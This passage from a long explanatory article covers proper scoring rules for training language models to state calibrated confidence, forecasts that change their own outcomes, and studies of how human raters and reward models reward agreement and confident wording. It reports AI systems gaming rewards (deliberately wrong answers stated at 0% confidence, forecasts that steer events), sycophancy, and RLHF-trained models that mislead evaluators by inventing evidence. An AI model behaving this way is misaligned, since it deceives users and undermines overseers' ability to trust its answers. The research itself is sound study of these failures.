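There are infinitely many other proper scores, and all have the same geometry. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; journal version 2007) gives the general theorem. An honest forecaster's expected score can be plotted as a curve against the true probability p. For any fixed report q, the expected score is a straight line in p, because it is a weighted average of the score if right and the score if wrong. A score is strictly proper exactly when the honest curve is strictly convex (it bends upward everywhere) and the line for each report q touches the curve at p = q. A strictly convex curve lies above each of its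 tangents except where they touch, so a dishonest report always has a lower expected score than an honest one.

*Proper scoring rules for estimation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the first general version of this result to McCarthy in 1956. Savage's 1971 paper used proper scores as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. On his approach, a person's degree of belief can be inferred from what they would report under a proper score.

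### Adding correctness to the Brier score

Used alone, the Brier score can reward a deliberately wrong answer when the model also chooses the answer. If the model gives an answer with a 50% chance of being right and honestly states 50% confidence, its expected penalty is 0.25. If it instead gives an absurd answer that is certain to be wrong and states 0% confidence, its penalty is zero. Damani and colleagues warn that two earlier methods, which rewarded calibration alone, could encourage this behavior.

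Their own reward, correctness minus the Brier score, closes the loophole. Correctness is worth p on average, so the expected reward is

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

For any answer, the model earns the highest expected reward by stating its actual probability of being right, because the subtracted term is zero only at q = p. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. The absurd reply earns 0, and the coin-flip guess, reported with honest confidence, earns 0.25.

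This works only if correctness has a weight of at least 1. If a right answer earned only half a point before the Brier penalty, an honest answer with a 25% chance of being right would have an expected score of 0.125 − 0.1875 = −0.0625, and deliberate failure would again score higher.

The reward is also higher for a model that assigns more confidence to the answers that are more likely to be right. A model that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence earns 0.25 on average. Suppose instead that half of its answers are 80% likely to be right, the other half are 20% likely, and it reports those probabilities. Its accuracy is the same, but it earns 0.34 on average, the mean of 0.64 and 0.04.

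But the reward doesn't train a model to abstain. If "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer given at 0%, it earns 0, which is less than the p² expected from any guess with some chance of being right. A model trained this way should still guess the stranger's birthday and attach a confidence of 0.3%. The user, or a rule in the software, then has to decide whether such an answer is worth showing.

The combined reward, correctness minus the Brier score, can be derived exactly from the penalty for wrong answers. Multiplying the penalty scheme's scores by 1 − t makes a right answer earn 1 − t and a wrong one lose t. If the model answers only when its stated confidence q is above t, its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is q − q²/2 for a right answer and −q²/2 for a wrong one. These scores are half the combined reward, so training on that reward amounts to preparing the model for users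 whose thresholds could lie anywhere from 0 to 1.

Rescaling a proper score during training can stop it from rewarding honest confidence. Gneiting and Raftery warn that "skill scores", which divide a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the largest possible improvement, are generally improper even when the original score is proper. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can have a similar effect. With only two replies in a group, the higher-scoring one always gets a weight of +1 and the other −1, however large the margin. Pairwise labels cause the same distortion. If the replies claim 70% and 100% confidence in an answer that is right 70% of the time, the overconfident one gets an average weight of +0.4.

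Subtracting the average without dividing keeps the margins. The overconfident reply then gets +0.045 when the answer is right and −0.255 when it is wrong, for an average of −0.045. Larger groups that contain both right and wrong answers can also reduce the distortion that dividing causes. Damani and colleagues left out the division because they thought doing so might help the model learn from cases of extreme miscalibration.

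### Why the logarithmic score fails here

The logarithmic score can't replace the Brier score in this reward, even though it is also proper. With one point added for correctness, an answer with probability p of being correct, stated at confidence p, has an expected reward of p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). An answer that is certain to be wrong, stated at 0% confidence, gets 0 because the logarithm of 1 is 0. That is more than the expected reward for an answer with a 50% chance of being correct, stated at 50% confidence, which is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19.

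| Chance that the answer is right | Honest reward with the Brier score | Honest reward with the logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |

The break-even probability is just under 65%. When the model's best answer is less likely than that to be right, the model scores higher by giving a plainly false answer and reporting zero confidence in it, which makes its confidence perfectly calibrated but its answer useless.

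Damani and colleagues attribute the problem to the score being unbounded. The points for correctness must outweigh the most that a model could gain on the confidence part by being wrong rather than right at the same stated probability. With the Brier score, that gain never exceeds 1. With the logarithmic score, it grows without limit as the stated probability approaches zero, so no finite number of points for correctness is enough for every p. But the flaw shrinks quickly as those points increase, and with five points for a right answer, the break-even p falls to about 2%. If the model may state only probabilities between 1% and 99%, the gain is at most ln 99, so about 4.6 points for correctness remove the flaw.

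### What the answer key leaves out

All these proofs assume that a program can eventually label the answer right or wrong. This is easy when the answer is a sum of primes but hard when it is a biography. Marking a biography wrong for any falsehood would penalize one bad date as heavily as an invented career. A question may also be ambiguous in a way the answer key doesn't record, as when someone asks about phones but means landlines.

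Even for a factual question, the score rewards predicting the answer in the key. If the key for a set of yes-or-no questions is wrong at random 10% of the time, a model with a 95% chance of being right matches the key only 86% of the time. It earns the best score by stating 86% confidence, so it learns to understate how reliable it is. Systematic errors in the key are worse, because they can make a dishonest answer score best even under a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model is 90% sure that a dose is dangerous, but also 80% sure that the key, compiled from an outdated handbook, lists it as safe. Its best reply is then "safe, 80%".

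In practice, the checking program can also make errors. Damani and colleagues found that these errors could be significant in mathematics datasets and make training unstable, so they kept only problems with numerical answers. A language model used as the grader, as in several popular benchmarks, may occasionally mark a bluff as correct.

The check also covers only the claim that the question asks for. A reply can correctly state, with a well-calibrated confidence of 95%, that a painkiller is safe with someone's blood-pressure tablets, but omit that it is dangerous with their kidney disease. It earns the same reward as a reply that includes the warning. Emphasis doesn't affect the score either. If the confidence field contains 60% but the prose above it reads "you have nothing to worry about", only the 60% counts. *Why language models hallucinate* acknowledges that its three categories of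 right, wrong and "I don't know" leave out hedges, clarifying questions and details that a model omits because it is unsure of them.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

The proofs assume that the model's forecast doesn't affect p. McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956, but it fails when people act on a forecast in ways that change p. Researchers call such forecasts performative.

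*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. The higher the probability it gives, the more readers withdraw their money. An honest forecast is one that is still accurate after readers have reacted to it, and in this example 10%, 60% and 90% are all honest forecasts.

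None of these gets the best Brier score. If the AI announces a run with certainty, the formula for the readers' reaction makes the true chance 94.6%, and the expected penalty is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the honest forecasts of 10% and 90%. The best-scoring forecast therefore also helps to ruin the bank. The expected penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), where q is the forecast and p is the true chance. The forecaster can't change the second term when p is fixed, but when the forecast moves p, the forecaster can shrink that term by making the outcome more predictable, even if the forecast becomes somewhat less accurate.

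Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper score has this weakness in some situations, and that under fairly mild assumptions about how people react, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest. The error is small if forecasts have little influence. For events with two possible outcomes, they show how to design scores that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honesty as desired, provided the influence has a known limit. This is impossible for three or more outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds that proper scores can reward experts for manipulating the world, and constructs a simple class of scores that avoids this manipulation in a model with audits.

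Sometimes no forecast can be accurate, because the forecast itself changes the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a Covid wave is above 50%. In the example, a wave is certain without distancing and impossible with it. Any forecast above 50% is therefore wrong because it leads the government to prevent the wave, while a forecast of 50% or less is too low because the wave is then certain. The paper proposes forecasting the chance of a wave separately for each policy, since forecasts of 100% without distancing and 0% with it are correct whatever the government decides.

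Separate forecasts create a new problem because only the chosen option is tested. Suppose a patient will pick whichever of two treatments has the higher forecast. Chen and Kash study choices of this kind in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*. If treatment A works 70% of the time and treatment B 5%, honest forecasts lead the patient to A, and the expected Brier penalty is 0.21. A forecaster who claims that A never works sends the patient to B, where an honest forecast of 5% has an expected penalty of only about 0.05. Because the patient never tries A, nobody finds out that its forecast was false.

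Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scores generally fail even with such conditional forecasts, and offer two remedies. The first rewards the forecaster for how well things turn out for the decision-maker, and adds a suitably scaled proper score. In the treatment example, the forecaster would earn a point for each cure, so steering the patient to B would lower its expected reward. The second remedy scores only the gap between the forecast and the true probability, (q − p)², which removes the gain from making events predictable. Estimating that gap without bias requires two independent yes-or-no outcomes under the same forecast, which aren't available for a one-time event such as whether a particular bank fails.

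How much of this applies to a language model depends on where its training questions come from. If the answers were settled before training began, no forecast can influence them, and the original proofs hold. The incentive to steer events arises when the reward depends on what happens after people have read the forecast. Even then, Oesterheld and colleagues show that some training methods avoid this incentive. If each update treats the observed outcomes as given and ignores how the forecast affected them, then repeated retraining, if it converges, converges to an honest forecast.

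## What human raters choose

The earlier calculations used invented voting percentages. Researchers have measured real ones by analyzing existing preference datasets and running experiments that vary one property of an answer, such as its tone. People usually prefer true answers, but agreement, confident wording and time pressure can weaken or reverse that preference.

### Agreement with the user

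*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) examines which features of an answer predict a rater's choice, using 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of crowdworkers' comparisons. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and assertiveness. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted the raters' choices in 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

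All else equal, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of being chosen.

This regression doesn't separate flattery from agreement with a user who is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated the two in three datasets in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. A language model judged whether each user's claim was valid and rated each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The gap in the next table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was more agreeable than the rejected one, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

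| Dataset | Who chose | Gap overall | Gap on valid factual claims | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

Much of the preference for agreement is therefore a preference for replies that agree with correct users. The comparisons that matter most for sycophancy are those in which exactly one reply agreed when it shouldn't have. The published shares imply that raters chose that reply 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. Raters were better at rejecting replies that wrongly contradicted a valid claim. When exactly one reply did this, they chose the other 59%, 74% and 61% of the time, respectively.

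A language model produced the validity and agreement labels, and two other models matched only 71–78% of its judgments about inappropriate agreement. Random labeling errors pull the preference percentages toward 50%, so the true preferences may be somewhat stronger. The overall gap was positive in every dataset, whichever of the three models supplied the labels.

The result for invalid moral claims fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, as in Chatbot Arena. But the datasets also differ in their topics, their instructions and the models that wrote the replies. And Chatbot Arena's users slightly preferred the less agreeable reply (a gap of −3.5%) when they had made an invalid claim and seemed open to correction. In Community Alignment, the gap for US annotators on invalid factual claims was +10.1%, but this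 came from only 375 comparisons.

Sharma and colleagues also tested directly whether people prefer the truth to a persuasive falsehood. For each of 266 misconceptions, a model wrote one paragraph refuting it and another defending it, and five crowdworkers said which was better. The easiest misconceptions, such as "sound can travel through a vacuum", were those to which Anthropic's Claude 2 model assigned the lowest probability of being true. The hardest included "the sun is yellow when viewed from space". The crowdworkers tended to prefer the refutation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

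The test was unusually demanding in one respect, because each defense was the one a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 drafts, while the refutations were not selected this way. The crowdworkers were also told not to look anything up. But they were judging someone else's mistake and had no belief of their own to protect. Sharma and colleagues call the dataset a proof of concept and warn that a few of its "misconceptions" may be true.

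People also value agreement when the subject is their own conduct. In a study from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng et al., 2025; published in *Science* in 2026), participants considered AI advice on one of four hypothetical conflicts with another person. A sycophantic reply raised their rating of its quality by 0.63 points (95% interval roughly 0.3 to 1.0) from a baseline of about 4.9. It also raised their willingness to use the AI again by 0.82 points, their trust in its performance by 0.46 and their moral trust in it by 0.59.

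The same replies made participants surer that they were in the right, by 2.08 points from a baseline of 3.5, and less willing to repair the relationship, by 1.34 points from 5.1. The ratings show that people can give higher marks to advice that has these effects. They don't show that people prefer factual errors, because there is no set of correct answers for a quarrel.

### Confident wording, hedges and refusals

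A rater who can't easily check a claim may judge it by how it sounds. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this with 1,500 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from five models. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound authoritative or cautious, or to vary the complexity of their language. Crowdworkers marked each text for factual errors, and the three authors carefully checked a sample of 300.

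| Hidden instruction on tone | Texts with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Texts with factual errors, according to the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative texts, which contained the most. The cautious texts contained fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own checks weren't strictly unbiased, and with about 60 texts per instruction, each of their percentages is based on at most about 15 faulty texts. The crowdworkers' percentages are based on far more texts, and those percentages fell by more than two-thirds from the cautious tone to the authoritative one.

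Texts that sounded more assertive also got higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. The correlation alone doesn't show whether raters reward assertiveness or perceive good answers as more assertive.

In an earlier experiment with 900 texts, Hosking and colleagues asked one group of crowdworkers to mark errors and another to rate overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating more than any other fault, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. This result is relevant to the guessing threshold, which depends on how raters compare a wrong answer with "I don't know". But the models were refusing tasks they should have been able to do, such as summarizing an article. Raters might be kinder to a model that admits it doesn't know an obscure date.

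Hedged answers also do slightly worse in preference data. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four preference datasets for phrases such as "I'm not sure" and "I'm certain". Expressions of doubt appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly rarer in chosen texts, at 2.72% against 2.95%. The raters slightly favored plain statements with no comment on confidence.

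These counts don't control for accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues gave nine models multiple-choice questions, the hedged answers were right 32% of the time and the emphatic ones 53%. A rater who avoids hedged answers may partly be avoiding wrong ones, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from a dislike of hedging itself.

### Persuasive errors under time pressure

Training on human approval can make a model's errors harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people evaluate answers that two models gave before and after such training. Both models had 7 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards.

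In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, who had three minutes per question. In the programming task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. Each task used 250 questions, and evaluators earned more money for correct judgments.

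| Task and source of the training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments made without a time limit | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, the two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

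Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. In the first case, the evaluators ended up less accurate than chance. According to their feedback, the trained reading model selected favorable evidence, invented other evidence, and built consistent arguments for false conclusions. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for.

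The evaluators were already close to guessing on the reading task before training, because three minutes is too short to read a passage of that length properly. The results therefore apply best to raters who judge an answer without having read the evidence. Wen and colleagues also built the programming reward to imitate their evaluators rather than taking it from human votes. The evaluators tended to try a few simple tests, and the reward correlated with their judgments at 0.59, nearly as well as their judgments correlated with each other (0.63).

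### Do better conditions produce truer choices?

The reading task also offers some evidence in favor of human judgment. Its answer key came from panels of three to five people with no time limit, so readers who weren't rushed could agree on answers to the questions that hurried readers got wrong. But this comparison assumes the panels were right, because the answer key is their consensus.

Giving the raters who supply the training data more time may not be enough. The reward model in the first row of the table learned from people who had no time limit, but the model trained with it still fooled evaluators who had three minutes. A reward model only approximates careful judgment, and the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' test had too little time to judge carefully themselves.

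Raters may not use sources even when they have access to them. Hosking and colleagues told their crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but paid them a fixed £0.60 per pair of texts, however long they spent checking. For texts generated without instructions on tone, the crowdworkers reported about a fifth of the error rate that the researchers found themselves. The researchers' careful checking caught many more errors, although they may also have had more expertise and motivation.

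A checklist is a cheaper way to direct raters' attention. In a study by Hosking and colleagues, some crowdworkers marked specific errors before giving an overall score. Their scores tracked nearly every type of error more closely than those of people who gave only an overall score. But the checklist didn't keep the judgments fully separate. When a text answered the wrong prompt, crowdworkers also marked it as less factual, even though its accuracy didn't depend on the prompt.

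Expertise helps less when time is short. Wen and colleagues selected evaluators for relevant experience and trained them, but the programmers' error rate still rose by 14 points. None of these studies randomly assigned raters more time, more expertise or better sources while keeping the answers fixed, so the separate effect of each is unknown.

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that long exposure to stressful or distressing work also shifts what a rater rewards. In a hypothetical example, rested raters choose a correction over a comforting falsehood 60% of the time, and strained raters 40%. If each group supplied half the labels, the dataset would show an even split, and collecting more labels under the same conditions would not change that.

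This is still a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions and outline a pilot study, but report no results. Preference datasets often record when a rater made a choice, but usually not the rater's workload, breaks or earlier tasks. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators, and it is unclear how far it applies to people who compare chatbot answers.

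### Do readers value calibrated hedges?

People use hedges well when they are penalized for mistakes. Zhou and colleagues had US participants play a trivia game about obscure capital cities with an AI called Marvin. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored zero for choosing to look it up. Each version of the game had 25 players and 50 rounds, with feedback after every round.

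When Marvin sounded certain only if it was right and doubtful only if it was wrong, players made the correct decision 97% of the time. In another version, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. Players' accuracy was 76% in those rounds and only 86% in the remaining 30, although Marvin made no further mistakes of this kind. When Marvin instead expressed doubt about five right answers in the early rounds, players' accuracy recovered fully, rising from 66% in those rounds to 98% in the later ones.

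The 97% is probably close to a best case, because no real assistant separates its right and wrong answers so cleanly, and Zhou and colleagues excluded the worst-performing fifth of participants. In a separate test without feedback, people relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, so an unhedged answer sounds confident even if the model is guessing. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) extends the concern about overreliance beyond English.

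Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, cite two earlier studies in which reliable expressions of uncertainty increased users' trust, satisfaction and accuracy. They also collected 50,000 ratings, from 0 to 100, of how confident various phrases sounded. Only 12,762 fell within one standard deviation of the average from the raters who followed the instructions most carefully. Some of the rest came from careless work, such as a score of 100 for a refusal to answer, but so many fell outside that range that it is risky to assume "probably" means the same thing to every reader.

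These findings are compatible with preference data, where hedged answers do slightly worse. A warning is useful to a player who loses a point for trusting a wrong answer. A rater comparing two chatbot answers usually loses nothing if the chosen one is wrong, so a warning is less useful to the rater, and the answer without one may read better.

### From biased labels to a trained model

A model's behavior after training depends on how hard developers optimize as well as on raters' bias, so even an exact measurement of that bias isn't enough to predict it. The largest effect in Sharma and colleagues' regression corresponds to raters choosing agreeing replies 56% of the time. By the KL-penalized formula, that preference would raise a 30% rate of agreement with a false belief to 35% when β is 1, and to 83% when developers optimize harder, with β at 0.1.

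The model may also generalize beyond the cases in the labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that raters who reward agreement with valid claims could still teach a model that agreement is rewarded in general. They audited the human labels without training a model on them. Wen and colleagues trained models but had no comparison model trained on error-free labels, so they can't separate the effect of raters' mistakes from that of the reward model's errors.

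## Experiments with reward models and preference training

Training on human votes mixes several possible causes of overconfidence, which experiments can separate. Researchers can give a reward model the same answer twice, changing only the stated confidence. They can also train the same model on sets of answer pairs that differ only in how the pairs were labeled.

### One answer, two levels of confidence

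Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took about 3,000 pairs from the benchmark RewardBench, each with a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the answers, drawing high numbers at random from 7 to 10 and low ones from 0 to 3. They explained in a system prompt that the number was the writer's confidence that the answer was accurate or helpful. The next table gives results for ArmoRM, a reward model for RLHF, and Tulu 2 DPO, a chat model whose DPO training allows its token probabilities to serve as a reward.

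| Comparison | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original pair: prefers the better answer | 92% | 75% |
| Better answer twice: prefers the copy with high confidence | 97% | 60% |
| Worse answer twice: prefers the copy with high confidence | 87% | 59% |
| Better answer with low confidence against worse answer with high: prefers the better answer | 41% | 64% |

ArmoRM rewarded high confidence in the worse answer almost as often as in the better answer, where rewarding it makes sense. Giving the better answer a low confidence number and the worse answer a high one made ArmoRM choose the worse answer in most pairs. Some of the worse answers are only less helpful rather than false, however.

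Leng and colleagues ran the test on 15 reward models, and all of them preferred high confidence for both the better and the worse answers. When the worse answer had the higher confidence score, ten models chose it more often than not. The effect was weaker without the system prompt. Thirteen models still preferred high confidence in worse answers, but ArmoRM's preference fell from 87% to 53%, and no model chose the worse answer most of the time when it had the higher score. Preference datasets rarely contain such prompts or scores, so the models probably generalized from something else, such as confident wording.

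### Stated confidence before and after training

To test whether language models pick up this bias, Leng and colleagues compared two published models with their earlier versions, which had been trained only on example conversations. One of the published models was trained using RLHF with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, and the other using DPO. On six question sets, the earlier versions gave a wider range of confidence scores, while the preference-trained versions gave mostly high ones.

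They then trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B themselves, using PPO on about 20,000 prompts, and tried two remedies.

PPO-M corrects the reward model by training it on extra pairs in which high confidence is preferred to low confidence for the better answer, and low to high for the worse one. PPO-C leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts its output. It removes the confidence number from the reply, scores the rest, and compares that score with a running average of recent scores. Replies above the average get a higher reward for high confidence, and replies below it get a higher reward for low confidence.

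In both remedies, a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence number. A control run used the same prompts with the uncorrected reward model. The next table averages the published results over the six question sets, for models that reasoned before answering.

| Training | Llama: ECE | Llama: accuracy | Llama: AUROC | Mistral: ECE | Mistral: accuracy | Mistral: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
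| Example conversations only | 0.35 | 58% | 0.57 | 0.34 | 62% | 0.57 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.30 | 64% | 0.58 | 0.34 | 63% | 0.56 |
| Control: confidence requested, reward uncorrected | 0.35 | 64% | 0.54 | 0.33 | 64% | 0.55 |
| PPO-M | 0.26 | 66% | 0.57 | 0.27 | 63% | 0.60 |
| PPO-C | 0.21 | 66% | 0.58 | 0.30 | 64% | 0.60 |

Leng and colleagues conclude that ordinary PPO harms calibration, but expected calibration error rose in only 11 of their 24 comparisons, which covered both models with and without reasoning.

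Changes in accuracy partly hide how the models' confidence changed. If a model is overconfident in every group of answers, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. By that estimate, ordinary PPO raised average confidence by only about one percentage point, to 94% for Llama and 97% for Mistral. Llama's ECE fell because its accuracy rose by six points. The damage was clearer in the control run, where the uncorrected reward model scored the confidence numbers directly. Llama's estimated confidence rose to 99%, although Mistral's barely changed.

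PPO-M and PPO-C both lowered average ECE for both models, including for direct answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Llama's ECE was 0.26 after ordinary PPO, 0.19 after PPO-M and 0.15 after PPO-C, while accuracy stayed between 74% and 77%. Scores on a test of general conversation hardly changed.

CDPO, a DPO version of the same idea, adds PPO-M's extra pairs to the usual DPO training. Leng and colleagues applied it to a Mistral model that had already been through DPO. The model's average ECE fell from 0.33 to 0.18 and its AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.66, while accuracy stayed near 65%. However, ordinary DPO alone, on the same answers without confidence numbers, lowered ECE to 0.24, so more preference training doesn't always make a model more overconfident. The paper doesn't explain this drop, but one possible reason is that, where quality scores were available, the researchers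 had kept only pairs with a large gap in quality.

### Why ECE fell without a proper score

None of these remedies uses a proper scoring rule. With s as the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, PPO-C's reward is

score + 2 × (score − running average) × (s − 0.5).

The adjustment is linear in s, so it has the same flaw as the linear penalty compared earlier with the Brier score. Suppose a reply has a 70% chance of scoring one point above the running average and a 30% chance of scoring one point below. The expected adjustment is 0.8 × (s − 0.5), so claiming 100% earns 0.40 and claiming 70% earns 0.16. The running average also doesn't measure truth, so a polished wrong answer can score above it and earn a bonus for confidence.

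PPO-M has the same problem as the pairs made from Brier scores. If answers of a certain kind are the better ones in 70% of pairs, high confidence wins most comparisons, so a model that maximizes the reward will always express high confidence in such answers. The labels also don't favor a confidence score of 7 over a 10, because the researchers drew the high numbers at random.

ECE fell anyway because the models' confidence started so far above their accuracy. After ordinary PPO, Llama's estimated confidence was 94% and its accuracy was 64%, so almost any pressure toward lower confidence would have helped. PPO-M supplied that pressure by correcting the reward model. Before the correction, Llama's reward model preferred high confidence for 94% of worse answers and 97% of better ones. Afterward, it did so for 38% and 64%.

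Even the extreme confidence reports that an improper score favors can be better calibrated than uniform overconfidence. Suppose half of a model's answers have an 80% chance of being right and the other half have a 20% chance. The model's expected calibration error is 0.5 if it always claims 100% confidence, but 0.2 if it claims 100% for the first half and 0% for the second.

But in that example AUROC would rise from 0.5 to 0.8, whereas under PPO-M and PPO-C, Llama's AUROC stayed at about 0.57 and Mistral's rose by only about 0.04. Most of the improvement came from lower confidence overall, not from better separation of right answers from wrong ones. CDPO did improve the separation.

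Training that pushes stated confidence up or down without a target value can also go too far. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, ordinary DPO on the extra data had brought the ECE for direct answers down to 0.015, but with CDPO it was 0.097. ECE doesn't show whether the stated confidence was too high or too low, but the higher error is what one would expect if CDPO kept changing the confidence after it was already about right. PPO-M and PPO-C may have avoided the extremes because training was short and a KL penalty kept the models near their starting point.

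### Hedged answers and agreeable ones

Most people express doubt in words, so a bias against numbers such as "Confidence: 2" might not matter much in ordinary conversation. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested verbal doubt by giving five reward models answers that began with either "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". The questions covered general knowledge, common sense and math. One of the models led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, and three others were close to the state of the art.

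All five reward models scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at ranking it above a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. A small penalty for hedging a correct answer would be reasonable, since a direct correct answer is more useful. But in the cases that caused this drop, a language model would get a higher reward for a direct wrong answer than for a hedged correct one.

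Fein and colleagues proposed correcting the bias inside the reward model, which represents text as a long list of numbers before computing a score. They averaged these lists separately for hedged and direct answers, and treated the difference between the averages as a "hedging" direction. They then removed the component along this direction from each new answer's list before the model scored it. This reduced the bias in all five models. The models still scored the direct version higher when they could rank the unhedged answers correctly, but now scored the hedged version higher when they couldn't. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

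The correction was harder to get right for explicit statements of low, medium or high confidence. For one Skywork reward model, removing the relevant directions raised the correlation between the confidence it preferred and whether it ranked the answers correctly from 0.18 to 0.39. For another, full removal lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while removing only half of the component left it unchanged. The second model's preference for confidence contained some information about which answers were right, and full removal discarded it. Developers would therefore need labeled answers to choose how much to remove for each model.

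The method failed on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues kept only questions whose answers a reward model could rank correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. With that suggestion, the models favored the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. When the suggestion was correct, they favored it 60% to nearly 100% of the time. Removing an "agreement" direction couldn't reduce the harmful agreement without also reducing the useful kind or causing other problems. This may be because human raters in the preference data mostly reward agreement with users who are right, so a reward model trained on their preferences would learn to score agreement highly. A hedge is easier to separate from an answer's content than agreement is, because the same words can precede any claim.

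These results concern reward scores on questions with known answers. Fein and colleagues didn't examine how much a language model picks up the biases during RLHF.

### A near-null result on agreement

Rewarding sycophancy could also damage calibration by teaching a model to be sure of whatever the user believes. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tried to produce this effect in Qwen3-8B. The reward was +1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer and −1 for contradicting it, with up to an extra 0.5 for words expressing certainty. Hedging earned +0.2. After 750 training steps with GRPO, expected calibration error on 1,000 multiple-choice questions was 0.103, compared with 0.097 for the original model.

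Despite the paper's title, this is close to a null result. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.38), and the 95% intervals overlapped almost entirely (0.082–0.135 and 0.075–0.126). A comparison model that learned from correct trivia answers had an ECE of 0.099. After Sahoo recalibrated all three models using 200 separate questions, the sycophancy-trained model had an ECE of 0.042, slightly worse than the trivia-trained model's 0.037 but better than the original model's 0.060, so there is little sign of lasting harm.

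The experiment leaves the larger question open, partly because the training may have been too weak. Before training, the model corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts, and Sahoo infers from a rise in the training loss that its behavior shifted only moderately. According to Shapira and colleagues' formula, a reward gap can't amplify agreement that the model almost never produces, and the KL penalty limited the change further. Sahoo tested only one model and calls for more seeds and longer training.

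The measure may also have missed the damage, because Sahoo computed confidence from the probabilities of the four answer letters, while part of the reward was for certainty expressed in words. A model could learn to write "definitely" without those probabilities changing much. The result suggests that this amount of training is unlikely to have a large effect on token probabilities, but it provides little evidence about verbalized confidence or production RLHF.

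### Pairs labeled by truth

The best argument for comparisons is that developers don't have to label them by taste. A program can check the facts in two answers and mark the more accurate one as the winner. DPO then trains on those labels as it would on human votes.

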